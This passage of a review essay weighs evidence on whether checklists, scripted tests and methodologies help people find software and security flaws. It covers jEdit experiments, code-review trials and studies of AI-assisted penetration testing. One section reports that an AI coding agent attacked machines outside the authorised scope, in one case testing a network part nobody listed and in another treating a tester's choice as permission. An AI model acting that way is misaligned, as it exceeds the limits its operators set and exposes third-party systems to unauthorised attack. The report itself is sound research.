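The hourly rates are a fairer comparison, but they describe what one student finds rather than what the group finds together. They come from 12 student teams for each technique, after the researchers removed one outlier from each group. The difference between 2.22 and 0.69 flaws an hour was statistically significant (p < 0.001). At the higher rate, a client who hired one student for three hours could expect six or seven findings. The whole group found about one distinct flaw an hour (185 in 186 hours) because many students reported the same flaws, so a client would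 need many students to get all 185.

In the previous section's invented example, a large group of exploratory testers could together find more than testers who use a list, even if each exploratory tester found less alone. The OpenMRS totals fit that pattern, because they compare the pooled work of 62 exploratory testers with a single set of written tests. But the hourly rates suggest that exploratory testing also did better per person, which was not part of the invented example. It is unknown how much of that advantage came from the term of practice.

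The size of the gap could also depend on how the researchers counted flaws. They counted two flaws as separate if a developer could fix one without fixing the other, and assumed flaws were separate when they could not tell. They merged three exploratory findings from different pages because all three came from one mistake in a shared search function, which they discovered only after people began repairing OpenMRS. If some of the 100 cross-site scripting flaws also share code, the true number is lower. The written tests found only two such flaws, so merging would reduce the exploratory total far more than the systematic one.

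The marking may also have given the students different incentives in the two exercises. In the systematic assignment, they earned credit for test cases that showed they understood a vulnerability, whether OpenMRS passed or failed them. In the free session, they had to submit a log of the vulnerabilities they found. According to the instructions, finding none was possible, and real penetration testers often work for longer than three hours without success. Even so, a student with an empty log had a good reason to keep trying. Professional testers are under similar pressure to find vulnerabilities, but it comes from the client and applies whether or not they use a methodology.

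Most of the students had little experience of security work when the course began, and their median time in industry of any kind was one year. Elder and colleagues do not think an industrial setting would have changed the results, but that is hard to know because experienced testers have their own mental checklists. A professional's exploratory testing may therefore be more systematic than a student's, and a professional may also gain less from a basic standard such as ASVS Level 1.

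The study does not really test the idea that procedures mainly make up for missing knowledge, which would mean that novices gain the most from them. Although these students did better without a procedure, they were no longer novices on OpenMRS by the time they explored it.

Elder and colleagues also analysed written answers from 12 student teams. Six teams mentioned expertise in connection with free testing, and four of them said that knowing OpenMRS mattered. Only one team mentioned expertise in connection with systematic testing. Another team guessed that systematic testing would become less efficient over time because new test cases would get harder to think of.

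### Why the two efforts disagree

The two studies found similar rates with systematic testing. The earlier study found between 0.55 and 0.94 flaws an hour using 137 test cases, and the later one found 0.69 using 131. Their disagreement comes almost entirely from exploratory testing, which found between zero and 0.40 flaws an hour on the older systems and 2.22 on OpenMRS.

Elder and colleagues considered whether the later study found more flaws only because it had more people. They divided its 185 findings by everyone involved, including three researchers who only reviewed the reports, and got 2.85 per person. The highest figure from the earlier work was 1.33, for the six people who tested OpenEMR. The earlier testers also had more time. The OpenEMR group averaged five hours each, and the lone testers of Tolven and PatientOS had 15 and 14 hours, while the students in the later study had three.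 A longer session can lower the hourly rate, since testers find the easy flaws first, but it cannot explain why people with more time found fewer flaws each.

Preparation is a more likely explanation. The students had spent a term attacking OpenMRS and had learned about the flaw that turned out to be most common in it. OpenMRS may also have been an unusually good target for exploration, which does well when a system has many copies of a flaw the tester knows. Across all four techniques, the researchers found 124 cases of cross-site scripting there, and a tester who knows how to spot this flaw can find it quickly. Exploration would do worse in a system whose main weaknesses were missing log entries, which many tests in the earlier test plan checked for.

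Individual testers probably matter as well. Only one person tested Tolven and one tested PatientOS, so a single weak or unlucky tester could produce the whole result. The average from 12 student teams is much less sensitive to any one tester's skill or luck.

Differences in counting explain some of the other disagreements between the studies, but probably not this one. The earlier researchers do not give their counting rules, but they seem to have counted each correct alert from the attack tool as a separate vulnerability, which would explain their total of 710 for OpenEMR. In OpenMRS, 787 correct alerts from two such tools corresponded to only 23 vulnerabilities. But counting differently could not have turned the zero findings in Tolven into a large number.

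The systematic rate stayed steady, as one would expect if written tests made results depend less on the tester. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only four systems and the exploratory rates compare one or a few people with an average over many. The test plans were also about the same size, which would tend to produce similar totals whoever ran them.

Elder and colleagues caution that their work is a case study and that a statistical test of which technique finds more vulnerabilities would need at least 10 to 20 more applications. This one application took four graduate students a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, with additional help from an undergraduate and the results of the students' coursework.

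### Written test cases are only part of a methodology

Both groups compared two ways of choosing the next step in a test, following a written test case or deciding on the spot. Neither group tested PTES, the OSSTMM or the NIST guide as a whole. The ASVS supplied the content of the written cases for OpenMRS, but not an order of work or a rule for when to follow up a promising result.

Most full methodologies leave room for both systematic and exploratory testing. A tester could explore freely during the vulnerability analysis stage of PTES and still follow the standard, and the OSSTMM leaves the searching to the tester. A company could also publish the recording rules that the 62 exploratory testers followed as a manual and call it a methodology, and testers who followed it would be doing what that group did.

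## Controlled experiments on checklists and scripted tests

The penetration-testing comparisons could not separate the effect of the method from the testers' preparation and skill. Researchers in neighbouring fields have run experiments that separate them better. In some experiments, the researchers assign people to a method at random, so the groups should differ in skill only by chance. In others, each person uses both methods on different parts of a program, so a strong tester raises the average result for both methods.

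Participants in these experiments read code for vulnerabilities, tested a text editor for ordinary bugs or checked documents for mistakes. None of the experiments involved breaking into a system, but they test the same basic claim, that people find more when they follow a procedure.

### A checklist against a reminder

In code review, a second developer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a web service. About 71 per cent had worked professionally as developers for at least three years.

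The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned each reviewer to one of four groups. The first group just reviewed the code. The second also read a message saying that the researchers were interested in security issues and defining a vulnerability. The third got the same message and a 22-item checklist, shortened from OWASP's 78-item checklist for code review. The fourth got the message and a seven-item checklist, with every item relevant to this particular code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the planted flaws, and the software warned reviewers who left items unanswered. The seven-item checklist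 was therefore about as helpful as a checklist can be without giving the answers away.

| Condition | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 | Both flaws combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Told to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| Same, with 7-item tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

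Braz and colleagues report that the three groups who were thinking about security were "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability (p < 0.001). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are detections divided by misses. The detection rate rose from 12 to 54 per cent, a factor of about four and a half, which is still a very large effect for a few sentences of instruction.

Neither checklist added a significant gain to the effect of the instruction in regressions that controlled for experience, security knowledge, interruptions and time spent on the review. The estimates are imprecise because the three groups had only 117 people in total and there were only two flaws to find. For the tailored checklist and the MD5 flaw, a rough 95 per cent range runs from less than half the odds of detection to about four times the odds. The experiment therefore rules out a checklist effect as large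 as that of the instruction, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The reviewers' own explanations suggest why the checklists did so little. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 said it helped, often because it made them look at the code again. But ten of those who found a flaw said they would have found it anyway. Most of those who missed MD5 blamed a lack of knowledge, and one had considered it and judged it a good choice. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether the algorithm is strong, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

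One weakness of the experiment is that 357 of the 522 people who opened it left before the end. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it can't guarantee that the people who stay are alike. If the longer checklist drove away less patient reviewers, for example, its group would look better than it should. Braz and colleagues found no significant differences in experience between the remaining groups, which makes this less of a worry.

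### Why the comparison group needs equal attention

Braz and colleagues found that reviewers did just as well with the reminder alone as with OWASP's 22-item checklist. Had they compared the checklist only with no instructions, they would have seen detection rise from 12 to 51 per cent and probably concluded that the checklist works extremely well.

The same effect appears when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Naiakshina and others asked 40 computer science students to build a system that stored passwords. Of the 20 students who were asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved at least some security. The other 20 received no instruction about security, and none of them stored the passwords securely.

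Testers who are given a new method usually also get a training session, a reason to take the task seriously and the knowledge that somebody will look at their results. In a fair comparison, an attention-only control group gets all of these without the method. Most claims that a testing methodology works lack such a group. Without one, a company that adopts a methodology and then finds more flaws cannot tell whether the methodology or something that came with it was responsible.

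### Three experiments on a text editor

Like Elder and colleagues, other researchers have compared exploratory testing with testing from written cases (often called scripted testing), but they used ordinary defects in jEdit, an open-source text editor. One defect crashed the editor when the user asked to go to a very large line number.

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the first of these experiments in 2007. Each of the 79 students wrote test cases for one set of jEdit's features, which took seven hours on average. Each student then tested in two 90-minute sessions, using the written cases in one and exploring a different set of features in the other. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups, one of which explored first. The researchers had also planted about 25 defects in each set of features, in addition to the real ones.

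The students found an average of 7.04 defects with exploratory testing and 6.37 with test cases. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.088), so the researchers could not conclude that either was better.

Many students had complained about the time limit, which may have kept them from finishing their test cases. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, therefore repeated the experiment with 51 students, no time limit, and fewer features for each student to test. Students found slightly more defects with test cases than without them (an average of 6.06 against 5.47), but again the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093).

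The two methods differed much more in the time they took. Students in the replication spent an average of 4.6 hours exploring and 19.5 hours using test cases, including 14.1 hours writing the cases. They found 1.49 defects an hour by exploring and 0.33 with test cases. Counting only the time spent running tests, the rate with test cases rose to 1.32, which was not significantly different from the rate for exploring. The students recorded their own hours because they worked at home.

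*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reported a very different result on the same editor. The participants were 46 students, chosen from the top 65 per cent of a course, and 24 practitioners from three companies. Each person used either exploratory testing or test cases in a single 90-minute session. Those using exploratory testing found an average of 8.34 defects, while those using test cases found 1.83, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

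| | 2007 experiment | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Methods per person | both | both | one |
| Time limit | 90 minutes to run tests | none | 90 minutes for everything |
| Average time writing test cases | 7 hours | 14.1 hours | part of the 90 minutes |
| Defects per person, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
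| Defects per person, with test cases | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |

The time limit probably explains most of the difference. Participants in Afzal and colleagues' experiment had to write and run their test cases in the same 90 minutes, and Afzal and colleagues suggest that this caused the gap. A rough calculation supports their explanation. Students in the replication spent 73 per cent of their scripted time writing. If Afzal's participants split their time the same way, they had about 25 minutes left to run tests. The 2007 students found 6.37 defects in 90 minutes of running tests, and at that rate 25 minutes would produce about 1.8 defects, almost exactly what Afzal and colleagues observed.

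Their explorers, meanwhile, did about as well as those in 2007. So the result is weak evidence about whether written test cases make a tester better or worse at noticing defects. It does show that writing them takes a lot of effort for a single short test. A tester who already has a set of cases, such as OWASP's catalogue, avoids much of that effort.

Afzal and colleagues also do not say whether they assigned people to the methods at random. One group could have had better testers, through chance or selection, but that seems unlikely to have produced a gap of more than four to one.

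### False reports and difficult defects

Students submitted more false reports when they used written test cases. A report counted as false if it was a duplicate, if nobody could understand it or if it described a defect that did not exist. In 2007, students submitted twice as many false reports with test cases as without them. In the replication, they averaged 2.90 false reports each with test cases and 1.84 when exploring, and this difference was also significant.

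In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, testers submitted an average of 1.26 false reports with test cases and 0.77 with exploration, a difference that was not significant. But the scripted testers also submitted far fewer real defects, so about 59 per cent of their reports were correct, compared with 92 per cent for the explorers. The separate figures for students and practitioners imply more false reports from the explorers than the total does, but even with the higher number, 87 per cent of the explorers' reports would be correct.

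Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that testers who use test cases report each mismatch between the expected and actual results without asking what caused it. One fault can then produce several reports, and a mistake in the test case can produce a report of a defect that doesn't exist. This happened even though the testers had written the cases themselves, and it might be worse for testers who follow someone else's.

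The experiments also offer evidence on whether people who concentrate on finishing a procedure miss defects that take several steps to reveal. In the replication, defects that appeared only under three or more conditions accounted for 16 of the 309 valid reports from test cases and 12 of the 281 from exploration. The mix of severities was also nearly identical. Under Afzal and colleagues' time limit, explorers submitted 30 reports of such defects, while people with test cases submitted two. Explorers also reported 23 critical defects, compared with two reported by people with test cases. Testers who are short of time seem to write cases for simple situations first and never reach the others.

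The replication also offers some evidence on shared blind spots. Together, the students found 46 different defects, 44 with test cases and 40 by exploring. If written cases had led everyone to the same places, the test-case total should have been clearly lower. But each student wrote their own cases, so there was no shared list that could have caused them all to miss the same defects.

### Michael Bolton's criticism

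In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, a consultant who teaches exploratory testing, criticised the 2007 experiment. He could have used it as an advertisement, since exploratory testing took the students far less time, but he declined because he thought the design was too weak to support either side.

Bolton mainly objects that the 2007 paper compared efficiency without counting preparation. The scripted approach took 8.5 hours, including seven hours of preparation, while exploratory testing took 1.5 hours, but the paper didn't mention the preparation time until its eighth page. He asks what the exploratory testers might have found with seven more hours.

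The replication partly addresses this fair objection. Itkonen and Mäntylä counted all the hours and concluded that exploration was much more efficient. But students who explored for longer did not find more defects. The correlation between hours and defects was 0.03 for exploration and 0.45 for running test cases. This doesn't prove that extra time is useless, since some slow students may have been weak testers. It does suggest that inexperienced explorers run out of ideas, and some students reported feeling lost and not knowing which area to test next.

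Bolton also objects that most of the students were novices. Sixty-three had never tested software professionally, and exploration is supposed to depend on skill. He compares the experiment to a study of novice jugglers, who would drop about as many objects whether they were juggling balls or knives. He adds that the paper mentions no training in exploration. According to the replication paper, the students had a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing, which is little preparation for a method that relies on judgement. Itkonen and Mäntylä say the training was the same in both years.

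Bolton's other criticisms are harder to answer with more data of the same kind. Exploratory testers normally return to an area several times and use what they learned on earlier visits, which a single session doesn't allow. The researchers also counted defects without watching how the students found them. Bolton sees scripted and exploratory testing as two ends of a scale, and a tester with a list may still abandon it when something interesting happens. The researchers did not record how often the scripted testers did that.

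### Reading documents for defects

Some of the oldest experiments concern software inspection, in which several people search a document for defects separately and then meet to combine their findings. Reviewers usually read without guidance or work from a checklist. Adam Porter and colleagues suspected that both approaches waste effort because reviewers who share the same general task duplicate each other's work on some defects and overlook others.

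In some three-person teams, each member received a different written procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of defect. According to Porter's summary for the University of Maryland, the participants were 48 graduate students in 1993 and 21 professional developers at Lucent Technologies in 1995. Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the defects than teams with checklists or no guidance, and teams with checklists did no better than those with no guidance.

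This is the most encouraging result for procedures in general, and it addresses the worry about blind spots. Reviewers with a scenario were better at finding the defects it covered and no worse at finding others. Teams with scenarios had detailed instructions and also divided the work, so the benefit may have come from either or both. A team of testers could divide the work without detailed instructions by giving each person a different part of the system.

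Including professionals makes it less likely that the result holds only for students. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* describes the work with professionals. Checklists tell people what to look for but not how to look for it, and the paper classes them with unguided reading as "nonsystematic" methods. The security industry talks about checklists in almost the opposite way.

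Other experiments on checklists disagree. Braz and colleagues report that Lanubile and Visaggio, like Porter's group, found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading of requirements. Akinola and Osofisan found none either, in a study of students who worked in different places. But Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist caught more problems and made half as many false reports. These experiments were small and used different kinds of material, so their results are all compatible with a modest benefit in some settings.

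A newer set of trials concerns security specifically. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) presents a guided way to check whether a web application's written requirements cover security properly. Its software matches words in a feature's description to security properties. If the description says customers can "export" their data, for example, the software selects confidentiality. The reviewer then receives the OWASP requirements for that property and answers four questions about whether anything is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or wrong.

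Villamizar and colleagues tested this on 56 computer science students, who had an hour to find 14 planted defects. In the first two trials, the comparison group had only OWASP's requirements and a list of defect types. In the third, it also had an older set of questions written from the viewpoints of a designer, a tester and an attacker.

| Trial | Students | Median share of defects found, guided | Median share found, comparison |
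|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 undergraduates | 54% | 23% |
| 2 | 8 graduates | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 23 undergraduates | 58% | 38% |

All three differences were significant, and the guided reviewers also made fewer false reports. This was fairer than a comparison with unaided reviewers, because all the reviewers knew they were looking for security defects and had OWASP's requirements.

Villamizar and colleagues excluded anyone who found fewer than two defects, reasoning that such people were not trying. In the first two trials this removed three people, all from the comparison groups, which made the new technique look slightly worse. In the third it removed one person who had used the new technique, which made the technique look slightly better. Neither change could account for the whole gap between the groups.

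A bigger concern is how closely the technique matched the test. The researchers defined an omission as an OWASP security requirement that the document did not cover, and the technique gave reviewers a short list of exactly those requirements to check. Guided reviewers found 92 per cent of the omissions, while the comparison groups found between 23 and 33 per cent. The gain was much smaller for other defects. Guided reviewers found 45 per cent of the ambiguities, for instance, against 26 to 30 per cent in the comparison groups.

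That pattern may explain why a tailored list helped here when Braz and colleagues' tailored checklist did not. It is hard to notice that something is missing without a list of what should be there. The MD5 flaw was in plain view, and the people who missed it mostly needed knowledge the checklist did not contain. The written tests for the medical systems also fit this explanation, since they were good at catching missing log entries and missing password rules.

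### How much carries over to expert attackers

The reminder to focus on security probably would not affect penetration testers, because they already know that their job is to find security flaws. A narrower reminder might still matter, as the logging assignment may have for the OpenMRS students.

Experts also have less to gain from a list of things they already know. Before the main experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code, reading it before they looked at the checklist. Both found both flaws. Among participants with a checklist, the most common reason for calling it unhelpful with MD5 was that they already knew about the problem. Experts facing an unfamiliar kind of system may have more to gain, but none of these experiments tested that case.

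Afzal and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the three on jEdit that included working professionals, who had an average of four years' testing experience. These practitioners found about ten defects each when exploring and 2.6 with test cases, while the students found 7.5 and 1.4. If procedures mainly make up for missing knowledge, using test cases should have reduced the students' defect counts less than the practitioners'. The students' counts fell slightly less in absolute numbers but more in proportion, so this comparison is inconclusive. The time limit also affected both groups so strongly that it could hide any such difference.

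The targets are a more serious obstacle. The jEdit testers could compare the program's behaviour with its user manual, whereas attackers look for behaviour that nobody described. Attackers also gain the most from combining weaknesses, but fewer than one in twenty of the valid reports in the replication concerned a defect that needed three or more conditions. An experiment on mostly simpler defects can reveal very little about how a procedure affects a two-day search for a chain of flaws.

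The findings on preparation time are easier to apply elsewhere, since writing a test case takes time whatever is being tested. For a firm that reuses its test cases, the comparison would be closer to the replication's figures for running tests alone, which were about equal for the two methods.

Finally, jEdit had many defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä estimate about six per thousand lines of code in one feature, and they warn against applying their results to software with very few defects. They suggest that testers might explore first to find most of the defects, then use more rigorous methods to find the rest. The OpenMRS students worked in the opposite order, and none of the three jEdit experiments compared the two orders.

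## How much results depend on the tester

The jEdit experiments had dozens of participants, so one unusually good or bad tester could not change the averages much. A penetration-test client may get only one or two testers, and their skill could matter more than any procedure they follow. Researchers can measure how much results depend on the tester by giving several people the same target and the same amount of time.

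### Twenty unaided testers on one network

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models change penetration testing. They recruited 40 people, graded their experience from résumés and project records, paired those with similar backgrounds, and randomly gave one person in each pair a language model. The 20 testers who worked without one provide a good measure of how much people differ.

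Each tester had eight hours and a private copy of the same four-zone network. Only the outer zone, or DMZ, was visible from outside. The office, operations and core networks sat behind a firewall, and a tester could reach them only by breaking into something in the DMZ and working inwards. Testers received one address and a list of what they were allowed to attack.

Yu and colleagues split each report into separate results, removed repeats and checked every claim against the evidence of what the tester had done. If a tester broke into a database and later exported more data from it, that counted as one finding. This left 112 of the unaided group's 139 candidate findings. Two experts rated the severity of each distinct finding in the study, and a third helped settle disagreements. Critical findings, such as complete control of a machine, scored 8 points, high-severity findings 5, medium 3,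 low 2 and purely informational ones 1.

| Measure | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean findings per tester | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Median findings per tester | 2 | 14 |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 |
| Best score | 158 | 135 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Distinct findings by the whole group | 62 | 104 |
| Testers who went outside the authorised scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
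| Out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 |

The unaided group's mean of 5.6 findings is misleading, because at least half of its members had two or fewer. The best tester earned 158 of the group's 535 points, or about 30 per cent. Without that tester, the mean score would fall from 26.75 to 19.8.

Most of the gap comes from a single obstacle, the firewall between the DMZ and the three networks behind it. All 20 testers got into the DMZ, but only three got any further. Those three had findings on an average of eight machines each, while the other 17 averaged 1.6. A client who hired one of the 17 would have learned a little about the DMZ and nothing about the networks behind it, and could not have told whether the firewall was sound or the tester had missed the way through.

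Experience does not explain much of this. Yu and colleagues classed 13 of the 20 as having sustained or extensive experience of penetration testing, so at least ten of those 13 never reached an internal machine.

The average unaided tester made about 9 per cent of the group's 62 distinct findings, and the average finding came from fewer than two of the 20 people. Seventeen of them never saw the internal networks, so not all of the other 91 per cent were flaws they had a chance to find and overlooked. On the other hand, the network had more flaws than the 62 findings covered, since other participants and an automated run demonstrated 66 more.

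### What the language model changed

The assisted testers used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester had both more findings and a higher score than the unaided partner. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

The language model's effect gives an idea of how large an improvement must be to stand out from the differences between testers, though a language model is not a methodology. The model helped typical testers more than the best ones. The median rose from two findings to 14, but the highest score in the study came from someone working alone.

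Scores still varied widely within the assisted group. Two testers who each used about 500 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) scored 12 and 135. Some of the variation came from decisions about when to stop. When the model's output indicated that no attack options remained, one tester instructed it to keep exploring and eventually reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

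The assisted testers found more, but 15 of them attacked or scanned something outside the authorised scope, compared with two unaided testers. Four of the 15 were responsible for 87 per cent of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but even without them the problem was far more common in the assisted group. One tester asked the model to check two authorised parts of the network, and it found a third and tested that as well. Another chose an out-of-scope option that the model had proposed, and the model then treated the choice as permission. All of these testers had a written scope, as any methodology would require, but this did not keep the model within bounds. Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers, such as a proxy that blocks connections to unauthorised machines.

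The assisted group's reports also took far more checking. They contained 411 candidate findings, compared with the unaided group's 139. Yu and colleagues rejected 25.5 per cent of the assisted group's candidates and about 19 per cent of the unaided group's.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same model with no human involved. It made 22 findings and scored 76 points, more than the typical assisted tester, but reached no internal machines. Judged by findings alone, it would look like a strong tester, but a client who mainly wanted to know whether an attacker could reach the core network would have learned more from any of the three unaided testers who got inside.

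### One model, one way in

Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks, 12 first got in through the same web application, GoFinance. Two of the three successful unaided testers got in through the network's gateway, but none of the assisted testers succeeded that way. One assisted tester told the model to attack the gateway, but the attempt failed and the model later got in through GoFinance.

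Testers who share a checklist may miss the same flaws, and so could testers who share a model. A client who hired several of the assisted testers would probably have heard about GoFinance several times and might never have learned about the gateway. A shared model could also make a second opinion less valuable, because two firms that appear independent may be relying on the same suggestions.

The results offer some support for this worry. The unaided group made 16 findings that no assisted tester made, including ten of high severity and one critical. But the assisted group made 58 that the unaided group missed, so it had more distinct findings in total despite any loss of variety. For this network, the results favor keeping the model and adding a few unaided testers to cover the assisted group's blind spots.

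It is also unclear how much of the convergence came from the model, because GoFinance may have been the easiest way in. Only three unaided testers reached the internal networks, and two of them used the same route, so there is little evidence that people working alone choose more varied paths. A third group using a different model would have helped to separate the model's effect from that of the network's layout.

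Models do seem to have habits. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran each of four models 100 times against a machine with three vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82 runs and Qwen2.5-Coder did so in 63, although the instructions listed the web application first. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite usually began with the web application. The models also failed in different ways, with Qwen declaring itself finished too early in 52 runs and GPT-4o-mini using up its 25 steps in 23 runs. All four models are now old, so the differences between them matter more than any one model's habits.

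That would be a reason to use several different models, but they may make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Neither result concerns penetration testing, where a model can see an attempt fail and try again, but they make it risky to assume that a second model will notice what the first one missed.

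### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real target, the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in scope. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active testing. Lin and colleagues scored severity on the same scale of 1 to 8 points and added points for technical difficulty.

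The professionals made between three and 13 valid findings each, with an average of 6.9. Their scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, so the average tester found about 14 per cent of the group's total. Most of the group found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

With 8,000 machines and ten hours, people were bound to look in different places, so this low overlap is weaker evidence about skill than it would be on a small target. The size of the target does less to explain the differences in score. Effort, measured as time spent actively typing, did not correlate with success. Preparation may have helped, since the top scorer had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the machine for the test.

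Some of the professionals worked through the stages of an attack in order and documented them carefully, while others jumped from one vulnerability to another. Lin and colleagues do not compare the two groups' scores, but they say that the two best testers combined automated scans with thorough manual checks, and that weaker testers relied too much on their tools.

One of those two top testers noticed a directory server that looked worth investigating, then never went back to it. Other participants reported that server as vulnerable. A rule to review all open leads before finishing might have prevented this oversight and would have taken little time to follow. This is only one case, but it shows how even a strong tester could benefit from a procedure for tracking work.

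Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS, their own system for coordinating several AI agents. It starts by writing a long task list, and when a scan finds something interesting, it can immediately send an agent to investigate. The better of its two versions made nine valid findings and would have placed second among the ten professionals. ARTEMIS was the only tester, human or AI, to break into an old server whose encryption modern browsers reject. The human testers gave up when the page failed to load, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could ignore the encryption warning.

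ARTEMIS missed other flaws that people had found. Lin and colleagues chose four of these and gave it hints of varying detail, and it found each one at least once when given a rough idea of what to look for. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising a promising pattern rather than carrying out the attack. A good checklist supplies this sort of hint. But a procedure can be too rigid. Another AI system, Incalmo, followed a fixed graph of tasks, got stuck in early reconnaissance and found nothing.

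### Code reviewers and usability evaluators

Results also vary between people in security code review. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how willing they are to report a suspicion. A rule about how much proof a report needs could change that willingness without making anyone better at finding vulnerabilities.

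Usability researchers have studied this problem for longer. Usability evaluators look for places where people will struggle with a product, such as a confusing menu. For *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same four recorded sessions and list the problems they saw. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20 per cent were found by all four evaluators, and 46 per cent were each found by just one.

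Researchers usually measure how far evaluators agree with "any-two agreement", the number of problems both evaluators report divided by the number at least one of them reports. If one evaluator finds 14 problems, another finds 17 and they have 10 in common, agreement is 10 / (14 + 17 − 10), or 48 per cent. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies by Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, reports average agreement ranging from 5 to 65 per cent, even though the evaluators in each comparison examined the same system with the same method. There was disagreement among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and over serious problems as well as minor ones.

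In the cognitive walkthrough, one of the methods in the review, the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks set questions about each action. This is much closer to a written test plan than to free exploration, yet evaluators still disagreed substantially. Hertzum and Jacobsen partly blame vague procedures and definitions of a problem, so clearer instructions might help. They do not think the effect can be eliminated completely, and their simplest remedy is to use several evaluators.

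Evaluators agree more when they see the same evidence. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 agreement figures, with a median of 27 per cent overall and 59 per cent where evaluators had watched the same people use the product. *Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, later added two results, which brought the average for studies where evaluators watched the same people down to 48 per cent. In that paper's own trial, four evaluators watched the same 16 recordings, and their average agreement was 41 per cent.

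This is probably the best reason to expect a methodology to make testers' findings more alike. Two penetration testers who send the same inputs to the same pages will see the same responses, much as two evaluators see the same recording. They may still interpret those responses differently. The usability figures also come from separate studies that used different products and different rules for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same problem, so shared evidence may not explain the whole increase.

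Severity ratings vary too. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recorded sessions. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. Of the problems that several people reported, 24 per cent in the moderated group and 30 per cent in the unmoderated group got a "critical" rating from one person and a "minor" rating from another. But the two experts in Yu and colleagues' study agreed on 90 per cent of their ratings. They worked from written definitions of each level, and their task was easier because someone had already demonstrated the flaws they were rating. Still, a methodology with clear severity definitions may well make ratings more consistent, even if it doesn't help testers find flaws.

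### How large an effect would have to be

The results of the ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study show how easily differences between testers can hide an improvement. Suppose a methodology adds two valid findings to a tester's total, which is almost 30 per cent of the ten testers' average. If a client picked two of the ten at random and gave the methodology to one, there would be a 31 per cent chance that this tester still had fewer findings than the other. Even if the methodology doubled a tester's findings, the chance would be 18 per cent.

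Larger groups help, though perhaps less than expected. With ten such professionals in each group and the same variation in both, the averages would have to differ by about 3.4 findings, an improvement of about 50%, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a methodology really did improve results that much, a study of this size would reach that threshold only about half the time.

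Scores can depend on individual testers even more than counts do, because a few people earn so many of the points. In Yu and colleagues' study, the best unaided tester raised the group's mean score by 35 per cent. In an experiment of that size, a methodology could therefore appear to improve scores by a third only because one exceptional tester was assigned to the group using it.

Some effects are large enough to show despite the differences between testers. The language model nearly tripled the mean number of findings, and the reminder to focus on security in Braz and colleagues' experiment raised detection from 12 to 54 per cent. The gap of about 10 per cent between exploring and using test cases in the first jEdit experiment would not show in a penetration test with a few people on each side. Many capable people found very little in Yu and colleagues' network, so the lone explorer's failure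 to find anything in one of the medical records systems is hardly evidence against exploration.

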